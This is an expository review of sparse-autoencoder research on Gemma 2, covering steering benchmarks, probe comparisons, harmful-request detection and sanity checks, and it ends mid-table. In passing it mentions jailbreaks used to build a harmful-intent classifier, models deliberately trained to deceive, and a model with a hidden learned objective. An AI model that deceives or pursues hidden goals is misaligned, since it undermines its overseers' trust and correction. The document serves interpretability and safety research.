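$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,\|z\|_0$$

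The first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, includes some with about 131,000 features, of which only about ten are active at a time. Each feature $f$ has its own row $v_f$ in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector when it is active.

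Training does not label the features, so researchers have to do it afterwards. The usual method is to collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask another language model what they have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for Gemma Scope. These labels describe the text that activates a feature, which may differ from the text the model writes when a researcher activates the feature artificially.

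The simplest way to steer is to add the feature's direction to the activation vector while the model is writing:

$$x'=x+\alpha v_f$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Some researchers instead clamp the feature, which means they replace its value $z_f$ with $\alpha$, run the decoder, and add back the SAE's original reconstruction error. The other terms cancel, leaving $x'=x+(\alpha-z_f)v_f$. Clamping and adding are therefore equivalent on tokens where the feature was inactive ($z_f=0$).

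The steering strength $\alpha$ matters a lot whichever method the researcher uses. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) illustrates this with a feature for hair. At a low strength, the model continues "She saw a" with a woman in black clothes, as it might have done without steering. At a well-chosen strength, it describes a girl whose hair is a mess. At a high strength, it repeats the word "hair" until it reaches the length limit.

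### How AxBench scored steering

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared SAEs with other steering methods at two layers each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, some containing the concept and some not.

The prompting baseline put an instruction to include the concept, written by another language model, before the user's request. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, trained a small set of extra weights on examples containing the concept. Difference in means subtracted the average activation vector of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and used the result as the steering direction. The SAE method steered with the feature whose label had supplied the concept.

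Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning). It learns one direction per concept from the labelled examples and trains that direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model toward it.

For methods with an adjustable strength, they tried 14 values. Each concept came with ten instructions, of which five served to choose the strength and five to measure the result. A language model judged every answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

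$$\frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}}+1/s_{\text{instruction}}+1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from its own use of the benchmark. When the model was steered toward alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening", it answered correctly and then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When the model was steered toward China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it described Beijing and scored zero because it had ignored the question.

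The table gives average scores over the four layers. It also includes detection, the task of recognizing whether a text contains the concept. The measure for detection, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | What it uses for each concept | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
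| Prompting | the concept's description | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | labelled examples | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | labelled examples | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | the feature with that label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | labelled examples | – | 0.914 |

An SAE would score about 0.165 if one answer in nine were as good as the one about "good evening" and the rest scored zero. Prompting had a clear lead, which was wider on the larger model. On the smaller model, prompting scored 0.698 and 0.731 at the two layers, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and 0.509. On the larger model, prompting rose to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401. Larger models are usually better at following instructions, which helps prompting but has no obvious benefit for a vector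 added to the activations.

### A better detector that steers no better

The two SAE rows show that the choice of feature matters a great deal, at least for detection. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best separated the labelled examples instead of the one with the matching label. The SAE evidently contained much better detectors for many of the concepts than the ones the labels pointed to, so the lower score was largely due to the feature labels.

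The SAE's improved score, reached with the help of 144 labelled examples, was practically level with the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words and ignores the model's activations (last row). The task was probably too easy to show what activations can add. A text that a language model was asked to write about baseball is likely to contain words like "pitcher" and "inning", so counting words is nearly enough to detect the topic. The methods in the table that used labelled data all scored between 0.914 and 0.942, which makes them hard to rank.

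Choosing the SAE feature with labelled data did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157. Bad labels alone therefore cannot explain the SAE's poor steering result, although Wu and colleagues caution that the labels are a weak point. If a wrong label were the only problem, a feature that reliably recognizes the concept should have steered better than the mislabelled one. A more likely explanation is that recognizing a concept and producing it often involve different features. In that case, AxBench selected features by the wrong criterion and left the SAE's best steering features untested.

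### Which side had the advantage

AxBench favoured SAEs in one respect. Every concept came from an SAE label, so each was supposed to have a matching feature, which would not be true of concepts that users thought up. But using these labels could also hurt SAEs when a label was wrong. If Neuronpedia has labelled a feature "references to legal contracts" but it represents formal language, the judge will mark down the SAE for producing text that doesn't mention contracts. Prompting avoids this problem because it uses the words of the label and doesn't depend on the feature.

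The methods also had unequal information, because LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference in means could learn from examples of each concept, while the plain SAE got only a label. However, the SAEs had already taken a lot of compute to train. Google DeepMind has said that Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Researchers can spread that compute over millions of features, so whether it is a lot per feature depends on how many they end up using. Labelled examples also did not guarantee a high score, since difference in means had the same examples as ReFT-r1 and scored less than half as much.

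Wu and colleagues were not neutral in Boulesteix and her co-authors' sense, because ReFT-r1 was their own method. They also tuned the hyperparameters of the trained methods on ten concepts that overlapped with the test set. This is a flaw, but ten concepts out of 500 can have had only a small direct effect on the average. Even if ReFT-r1 had gone from zero to a perfect 2 on all ten, its average would have risen by 0.04, while its lead over the SAE was 0.378. They chose the settings by detection score, so ReFT-r1 might have steered better with settings chosen for steering. ReFT-r1 also loses to a prompt on their benchmark, which makes it unlikely that they built the benchmark to flatter it.

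The usual form of unequal tuning, trying too few of the baseline's settings, doesn't explain much here. SAEs were tested at 14 steering strengths per concept, while prompting had no strength to adjust. But nobody had searched over which feature to steer with. This is arguably the most important setting an SAE user has, since each dictionary contains 16,000 or more candidates.

### Filtering features by their effect

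Arad and colleagues proposed a criterion for this choice in May 2025. They distinguish input features, which mostly track what is in the text, from output features, which mostly change what the model writes next. To tell them apart, they first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation vector into token scores. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones the feature seems to promote most.

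They then give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer it strongly with the feature. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that now ranks highest and compute

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\text{size of vocabulary}}\Big)\times\text{probability}$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. A feature gets a high score if activating it makes the model likely to write one of the tokens it appears to stand for. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU and needs no labelled examples, so the method remains unsupervised.

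The hair feature has an output score of 0.81, although by the same group's measure of input features, the tokens that activate it have nothing to do with hair. A feature that activates on the word "primary" shows the reverse pattern, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. At high strength, it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Among the features that Arad and colleagues sampled, input features were common in the early layers and output features in the later ones, and few features scored high on both measures. This fits the AxBench result well, because choosing a feature by how well it detects a concept would tend to select an input feature.

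In the first experiment, filtering out features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of feature-related tokens in the generated text, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The random control is useful, but the measure is partly circular because it counts the same 20 tokens whose probability the output score is based on. Features with high output scores can therefore be expected to do well on it.

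The AxBench evaluation is a better test because its judge checks for the concept itself. Arad and colleagues reran the SAE method on the 9-billion-parameter model and copied the other methods' scores from AxBench.

| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
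| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's published scores. But the scores rose a good deal when they reran the experiment without any filtering. At layer 31, the unfiltered SAE scored 0.140 in AxBench and 0.387 in the rerun, and the strictest filter raised the score to 0.470. The rerun therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total gain at layer 31 and just under 30% at layer 20. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

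Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher either because AxBench's instructions were unavailable and they had to draw new ones, or because scores from a language-model judge are unstable. They also used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), a lower sampling temperature, and their own method of choosing the steering strength.

Another likely cause is the order of averaging. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as taking the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaging over answers. Arad and colleagues first averaged the concept, instruction and fluency scores over five answers, then took the harmonic mean of the three averages. Their order can never give a lower result and often gives a higher one. Suppose one answer follows the instruction but lacks the concept, another has the concept but ignores the instruction, and both are fluent. Taking the harmonic mean for each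 answer gives both zero, so their average is zero. Averaging first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of those is 1.2. Steering often fails in these two ways, so the change could raise an SAE's score a lot.

All this affects the comparison with other methods, because their scores come from AxBench's own scoring. The filtered SAE's lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is 0.07, while the change of set-up alone had added 0.247 to the SAE's score. Nobody knows what ReFT-r1 would have scored under the new conditions. (At layer 20, Arad and colleagues put the filtered SAE at 90.7% of the best comparable method. That figure matches LoRA's score, and against ReFT-r1 it would be 86.7%.)

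The filter also drops a concept from the SAE's average when its feature fails the threshold, but the concept stays in the averages for LoRA and prompting. The 0.546 therefore doesn't measure how well the SAE steers toward the excluded concepts. Arad and colleagues could have checked whether the remaining concepts were easier for every method by reporting the prompting score on the same subset. Even so, the rise from 0.293 to 0.546 within a single set-up is good evidence that some of the SAE's features steer much better than average, and that a user can find them without labelled data.

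### Relabelling features with tagged posts

In a paper of May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with tags that posters had chosen for their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted a tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They scored every pair of feature and tag with a version of F1, which is high only if the feature is active on most posts with the tag and on few others. After dropping tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs for each forum and layer.

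They steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with these features at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the average AxBench score was about as high as the score AxBench had reported for LoRA. The scores for including the concept came close to those for prompting, but prompting still had a higher overall score.

Their tuning was more careful than most. They adjusted the pipeline by hand on seven forums and layer 32, and held out four other forums and layer 17, where it also worked. They also used cross-validation, so they never scored a steering strength on the answers used to choose it. But when they tried Llama 3.1 8B, with its own set of SAEs, they "did not manage to steer it well". This may be due to those SAEs, or to settings that suited only Gemma.

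The comparison with LoRA is much weaker, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA but reused a score from AxBench, measured on other concepts and layers. Their concepts seem to have been easier, since the prompting baseline, which they did run, also scored clearly higher than it had in AxBench. They suggest that the model may understand simple labels like "baseball" better than the descriptions on Neuronpedia. If easier concepts raised the prompting score, they would probably have raised LoRA's too, and LoRA could then have come out ahead instead of tying.

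The concepts were also selected to suit the SAE. AxBench started with a list of concepts and measured how well each method could produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with a dictionary of features and kept the 50 for which a forum had a closely matching tag. They ranked the pairs by how well the feature detected the tag rather than by steering score, though they also tuned the pipeline by its steering results and used the output score as a filter. Still, the SAE had a good feature for every concept in their test. Their result shows that good SAE features can steer, but it doesn't show how often a user with a concept in mind will find such a feature.

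The method is also no longer unsupervised. It learns which feature to use from a large collection of posts that people have tagged, so the obvious baseline is a method given the same posts. One such method, difference in means, would take minutes to run. It scored 0.239 on AxBench's concepts, but it too might do better on tags like "baseball". Without this baseline, it is hard to tell whether the SAE added anything beyond what the tagged posts could provide on their own.

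One of Jørgensen and Hansen's side experiments does isolate the choice of feature. They compared features chosen by the pipeline with features chosen at random, keeping the original Neuronpedia labels on both. The chosen features steered better, even without the output-score filter. So the improvement isn't entirely due to simpler labels, and features that closely match a human category seem to be better for steering in general. This seems to conflict with AxBench's finding that choosing features by detection doesn't help. The results may differ because AxBench needed a feature for every concept on its list, however poor the match, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could discard poor matches.

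Earlier research had suggested that very sparse SAEs steer best, but AxBench used less sparse ones because only those had labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested whether this mattered and found that sparsity made little difference, which removes one possible explanation for the SAEs' poor results in AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen are more critical of the judge. A model steered toward Spain and asked for a code block wrote a comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it zero for the concept. The judge also gave an answer about a hungry horse zero for "cavalry". This strictness lowers the scores of methods that steer toward a related idea, which SAEs may do more often than prompts. In a small trial with Danish students, the human ratings were somewhat higher than the judge's, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

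### One strength for all features, or one for each

Jørgensen and Hansen also accuse AxBench of unequal tuning. They say that Wu and colleagues used a single steering strength for all features, whereas they themselves chose one for each feature. This would be a serious fault if true, because features can need very different strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 features at one layer of the smaller Gemma 2 model and measured the lowest strength at which each feature made the model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. A strength of 2 was enough for 23 of the features, another 39 needed 3, and 25 needed 5, while 12 did not produce that increase even at 20. A researcher who used only a strength of 3 would have written off more than a third of the features, many of which work well at 5.

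But the accusation appears to be wrong. The main text of *AxBench* states that the strength was chosen separately for every concept, and an appendix says the best strength depends on the concept. Arad and colleagues understood the procedure the same way when they repeated it. The instructions for Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code are less explicit. They tell users to pick the best strength on the evaluation set and then run the test set, which fits either reading.

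Jørgensen and Hansen's own data also suggest that this was not the reason for AxBench's low score. They reran the SAE baseline on 100 random features with the Neuronpedia labels and got results largely consistent with AxBench's. If they chose the steering strengths in this rerun separately for each feature, as they did for their own pairs, then doing so made little difference, and the improvement with their own pairs must have come from the features and labels.

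Their search was nevertheless more thorough than AxBench's. They tried 20 strengths, from 100 to 575, and chose between them using 15 answers at a time. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths and used five answers. With only five answers, each scored from 0 to 2, an unsuitable strength can easily score highest by luck. This luck doesn't inflate the reported score, which comes from the other five answers, but that score will on average be lower than it would be with a better-informed choice. This disadvantage applied to every method with an adjustable strength, including ReFT-r1 and difference in means, but not to prompting, so AxBench probably overstates prompting's lead somewhat. Since prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE, better strengths alone are unlikely to have changed their order.

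### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. But this doesn't matter to someone who just wants a text about baseball, since the model is already trained and a prompt takes almost no effort to try. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this, and describe steering with features as a kind of controlled damage to the model that makes it less useful in production.

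The objection is stronger if the purpose is to learn about the model. A prompt can make a model write about baseball without revealing where the model represents baseball. If steering with a feature produces the concept on its label, that is stronger evidence that the label is right than a correlation in one dataset. A score well below prompting's may be adequate for this purpose. The sensible baselines would then be other directions in the same activations, such as difference in means and ReFT-r1, or random directions. Some researchers also argue that SAEs are meant for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for, which AxBench doesn't test.

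### Later attempts to choose better features

If each feature needs its own steering strength, knowing that strength in advance would help. Khan and colleagues found that features whose directions lie close to many others in the dictionary tend to need less strength, probably because steering with one of them also pushes its neighbours. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.546 at layer 20. The correlation was weaker in most other cases, and a regression explained almost none of the variation in strength. A researcher could use crowding to decide which features to try first, but would still have to search for the right strength. The study's refusal counts are also rough, since the keyword classifier used to produce them caught only 57.5% of refusals.

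Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steer with a hundred or more features at once instead of one. The standard procedure ranks features by how differently they activate on examples with and without the desired behaviour, then selects the highest-ranked ones. Liu and colleagues made 32 variants of the top 100, each with half the features replaced by random picks from further down the list, and some of these mixed sets steered better than the original. They attribute this to feature splitting, the tendency of an SAE to spread one idea over several similar features, some of which rank low despite being useful. Their method therefore adds the close neighbours of the top features.

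The gains were modest. The largest was 4.5 percentage points, for making Llama 2 7B less toxic, and in one case on Gemma 2 2B the gain was 0.02. A more informative comparison is with contrastive activation addition, a baseline outside the SAE that starts from the same examples and is essentially difference in means. With the neighbours added, the SAE methods beat it on sentiment and toxicity with both models, by between 2.3 and 22 points. On a task about conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge, they beat it with Llama, but with Gemma all four versions scored slightly below its 60.3%. This suggests that a combination of many SAE features, chosen with labelled data, can steer better than the simplest supervised direction. Liu and colleagues did not include prompting among the baselines, so their results don't show whether SAEs have come any closer to it.

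The public leaderboard that Stanford NLP maintains for AxBench allows such a comparison if the reader compares methods on the same layers instead of using the column of averages. It lists Arad and colleagues' filtered SAE at 0.508 and ReFT-r1 at 0.543, but the SAE's average covers only the two layers of the larger model. ReFT-r1 averages 0.516 on those two layers, so the methods are nearly level, apart from the differences in scoring. HyperSteer, a trained network that generates steering vectors from written descriptions, is first with 0.917, against 0.894 for prompting. Its average also covers only two of the four layers, and prompting averages 0.903 on those two. This reduces the margin from 0.023 to about 0.014, which may well be within the judge's noise. Changing activations can therefore match a prompt on this benchmark, but the method that does so was trained to steer, and no SAE on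 the leaderboard scores much more than half as high as prompting.

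## Detecting concepts with sparse autoencoders: which tasks are a fair test

AxBench's detection task was too easy to show what SAEs add. In early 2025, two studies set harder detection tasks, and SAEs did worse than the baselines on those too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then cut back its SAE research. Defenders replied that such tasks favor the baselines because someone names the concept in advance, and that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody has named. In 2026, a further study found that several standard tests hardly distinguish a trained SAE from one that is partly random, which is a problem for both sides.

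### A probe on activations and a probe on features

An ordinary probe works directly on the activation vector $x$. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and learns the weights $w$ from labelled examples. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, $w$ has 3,584 entries. Researchers call this a dense probe because it uses all of them.

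An SAE probe first runs $x$ through the SAE's encoder to get the feature values $z$, and keeps only a few features. The usual way to choose them is to compute, for each feature $i$, the difference

$$\big|\,\text{mean of } z_i \text{ with the concept}-\text{mean of } z_i \text{ without it}\,\big|$$

and keep the $k$ features for which it is largest. A classifier of the same type then learns one weight for each. With $k=16$, it has 16 weights to learn instead of 3,584.

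Having fewer weights could help an SAE probe when training data are scarce, because a dense probe can then fit accidental patterns, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less room to do so. But an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so $z$ lacks some of the information in $x$. The dense probe should therefore win when clean data are plentiful, and the SAE probe has its best chance when the data are scarce or misleading.

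### 113 datasets and a set of baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for such conditions. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. In most experiments, they probed Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text.

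They used five baseline methods, with ten hyperparameter settings each: logistic regression (the dense probe above), the same regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They compared these with SAE probes using a test they call the "quiver of arrows", which simulates a practitioner who trains every available method and uses the one with the best validation score. They recorded the chosen method's test score with only the baselines available, then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added. The change in test score measures how much SAE probes help someone who already has the baselines.

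With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score at any of these values.

For two other conditions, the validation data would have been a poor guide to which probe was better, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one, they flipped up to half of the training labels, and the SAE probe did worse on average. In the other, they trained on eight datasets and tested on altered versions, for example with the text translated into another language. The SAE probe often did worse here too. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99,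 but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations because it responded to the English phrase and hardly at all to the idea.

Some parts of the set-up favoured the SAE probes and others favoured the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used test scores to decide how sparse the SAEs should be and how many features to keep, which can only have helped the SAE probes. They acknowledge this as a slight leak. But they also used the same layer of the model for every dataset, and chose it by how well the baselines performed. A reader of their summary post objected that a concept might have a clean feature at some other layer. A dense probe can still detect the concept by combining many weakly related directions, but a probe limited to a few features cannot. Another commenter agreed that this favours the baselines somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. Nobody in the exchange had run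 the test with a choice of layers.

### Successes that shrank

Several results looked promising for SAEs before Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues improved the comparison. Kantamneni and Josh Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they wanted SAEs to win and were "initially tricked" more than once.

The simplest case was selection bias. Comparing the highest test scores made SAE probes seem to win on some very noisy datasets. When the researchers instead chose a method by its validation score, they could not reliably predict where the SAE probe would be better, so the wins were probably luck.

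A more instructive case concerns information spread over a whole text. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons. They had used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value over all the tokens, and had treated the baseline the same way by taking the highest value of each entry in the activation vector. This looks even-handed, but a high value of a feature means that its concept appeared somewhere in the text, while a single entry of the activation vector seldom has a clear meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling activations in this way works poorly. Their better baseline learns which tokens to look at:

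$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

The learned vector $q$ decides how much weight $a_t$ each token gets, and $v$ reads the concept from the weighted tokens.

| Comparison | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|
| Both sides use the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probe uses all tokens, baseline uses the last | 19.6% |
| Each side chooses between the last token and all tokens | 8.7% |

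The jump to 19.6% came from comparing an SAE probe that had the whole text with a baseline that had only one token. Still, 8.7% is higher than 2.2%, so pooling probably does help SAE probes on a few datasets.

SAEs also seemed good at revealing faults in datasets. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature was active on sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset labels as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of the labels. In another dataset, a punctuation feature separated human text from AI text, because the AI text more often ended with a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues first thought that only SAEs could reveal such faults. Then Neel Nanda, the senior author, suggested running the dense probes over a large body of general text to see which tokens they responded to most. The probe for AI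 text responded mainly to punctuation. The dense probe's most confident disagreements with the grammar labels also exposed mislabelled sentences.

Only part of this success held up. Kantamneni and Engels found the work considerably easier with SAEs, whose features already have public labels. They also expect their substitute, a dense probe, to miss a fault that is only the second or third strongest signal in the data, because the probe combines everything into one direction.

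### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results in March 2025. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

The task was to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose. The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. For the final test, Smith and colleagues used different collections of requests, two jailbreaks absent from training, and new innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 examples in this test set.

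The researchers expected SAE probes to beat the dense probe on the shifted set, because a few meaningful features should carry over to new jailbreaks better than the dense probe's 3,584 weights. Instead, the dense probe did better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted set. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 SAE features was nearly perfect on new examples of the familiar kind, but distinctly worse on the shifted set.

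To test whether the SAE was losing relevant information, they also trained dense probes on its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. The score fell by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the shifted set. A drop of 0.048 would raise the dense probe's share of wrongly ranked pairs from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because Smith and colleagues spent most of their effort on the SAEs. They suspected that the public SAEs captured too little about chat, so they trained new ones on conversations, fine-tuned the old ones, reset some of the features and mixed the probe's own prompts into the training data. Training on conversations closed about half the gap, and the other changes made little difference. However, the SAEs also helped the baseline. The team learned from one feature that only the harmless examples contained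 questions, and they removed this and similar giveaways before training any probe. If the giveaways had stayed in the data, they might have made the dense probe less accurate on the shifted set.

The choice of task is a bigger limitation. The dense probe scored 0.999, so the experiment, which found that SAEs were worse, could not have shown them to be measurably better. Smith and colleagues say they would have been content with an SAE probe that came close.

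They decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and move to other topics, such as comparing models before and after fine-tuning and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They did not abandon SAEs altogether. They say the probing result alone would not have changed their plans, and they also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench, a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and known defects of SAEs. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task on which SAEs win.

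### Would a perfect SAE pass?

Failing a test is weak evidence against a method if even a flawless version would fail. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used SAE features to remove unwanted concepts from classifiers, raised this objection in an exchange with the DeepMind team. Even if an SAE broke activations down into understandable concepts with nothing missing, a probe restricted to a few of them might do no better on shifted data than a dense probe, because "harmful intent", as the data's labellers understood it, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. According to Marks, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they use few concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about SAEs.

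He considers it a fairer test to let a person inspect the features and remove the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this on three of their shifted datasets, with a language model in place of the person. The model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions sounded, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than the SAE probes had lost through the shift, and did not help on the third. The ranking depended on the descriptions being accurate. For "living room", the feature ranked last was described as being about laboratory equipment, yet it did best of the eight on the French text.

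A DeepMind researcher replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if they can't do it and a probe that takes little compute can. That is a good argument about usefulness. Another reader suggested that predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, would better test whether SAEs find the model's own concepts. The right answer would then depend on the model's concept of harm instead of the labellers'.

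### Concepts nobody named

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026, first circulated in June 2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues turn this kind of objection into a general rule. In detection, steering and unlearning, the researcher names a concept and the method has to act on it. They accept that SAEs tend to lose on these tasks, because a dense probe learns from labels for exactly that concept and a prompt can simply state it. They argue that SAEs are strong when the task is to find the concept, as in "What makes readers click on a headline?" By "unknown" they mean that the researcher cannot say beforehand which concept answers the question, though the concept itself may be a familiar one, such as surprise.

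Their main example is a 2025 study by Movva and others on generating hypotheses. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings (numerical representations of whole texts), selected the features that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe each feature. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention this get more clicks". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the baselines, and human raters found them more helpful.

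The other example is Anthropic's work on how a language model arrives at its answers, which used a method closely related to SAEs. The model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it" and then one ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme. Changing the model's activations confirmed this.

Features also don't need to be reliable to be useful for discovery. A protest feature that misses half the headlines about protests makes a poor detector, but it may still lead a researcher to a hypothesis, which they can then test by labeling the headlines directly.

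It is less clear that the baselines in these discovery tasks were strong. For the study of hypotheses, Peng and colleagues list selecting entries of the text embeddings directly, prompting a language model, topic models and counts of short phrases, but they do not say how much tuning each received. Selecting embedding entries resembles using the max-pooled activations in Anthropic's study of biological weapons, since a single entry rarely has a meaning that a language model could describe. Prompting is the serious competitor, and its score depends on which model the researchers use, how many headlines they give it and how often they let it revise its answer. Movva also led the study of hypotheses, so the people assessing this evidence had developed the method. Peng and colleagues mention no competing method for the rhyming example.

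Simple baselines have done well on discovery tasks elsewhere. Ordinary probes found faults in the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues that nobody had named beforehand. Marks gives an example from his own work, where teams had to find out what hidden objective a model had learned. Searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline, although SAEs had seemed the best tool.

Peng and colleagues based their distinction on a survey of results that were already known, so it will fit those results. The survey has three kinds of task on which SAEs lost and two on which they did well. Even a grouping fixed in advance would separate the three losses from the two wins by chance one time in ten. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions to the distinction by citing good results with known concepts, including the output-score filter of Arad and colleagues.

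Still, the distinction has a basis apart from the scores. A supervised probe needs labels for training, while an SAE can list candidate concepts without them, so it is reasonable to hypothesize that SAEs should do better on discovery tasks. To test this, researchers would have to choose new discovery tasks before knowing how SAEs perform on them, and put as much work into prompting and text search as into the SAE.

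### SAEs with random parts

All these comparisons ask whether an SAE beats some other method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether a trained SAE beats one that researchers have prevented from learning properly. They made three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, while the encoder learns when to activate each feature.
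- The frozen encoder has random weights for activating features, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and may adjust each one, provided that its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

They trained these and a normal SAE on the same 500 million tokens, mostly with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and ran four common tests. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. In the interpretability test, one language model described a feature and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. Probing measured how accurately one feature, or five together, could identify a concept. The causal editing test measured whether an edit could make the model answer, for instance, that Paris is in Japan while still answering that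 Parisians speak French.

In the headline comparison, the best random version on each measure scored close to the trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these scores do not all come from the same random version, as the results for one common type of SAE show.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
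|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

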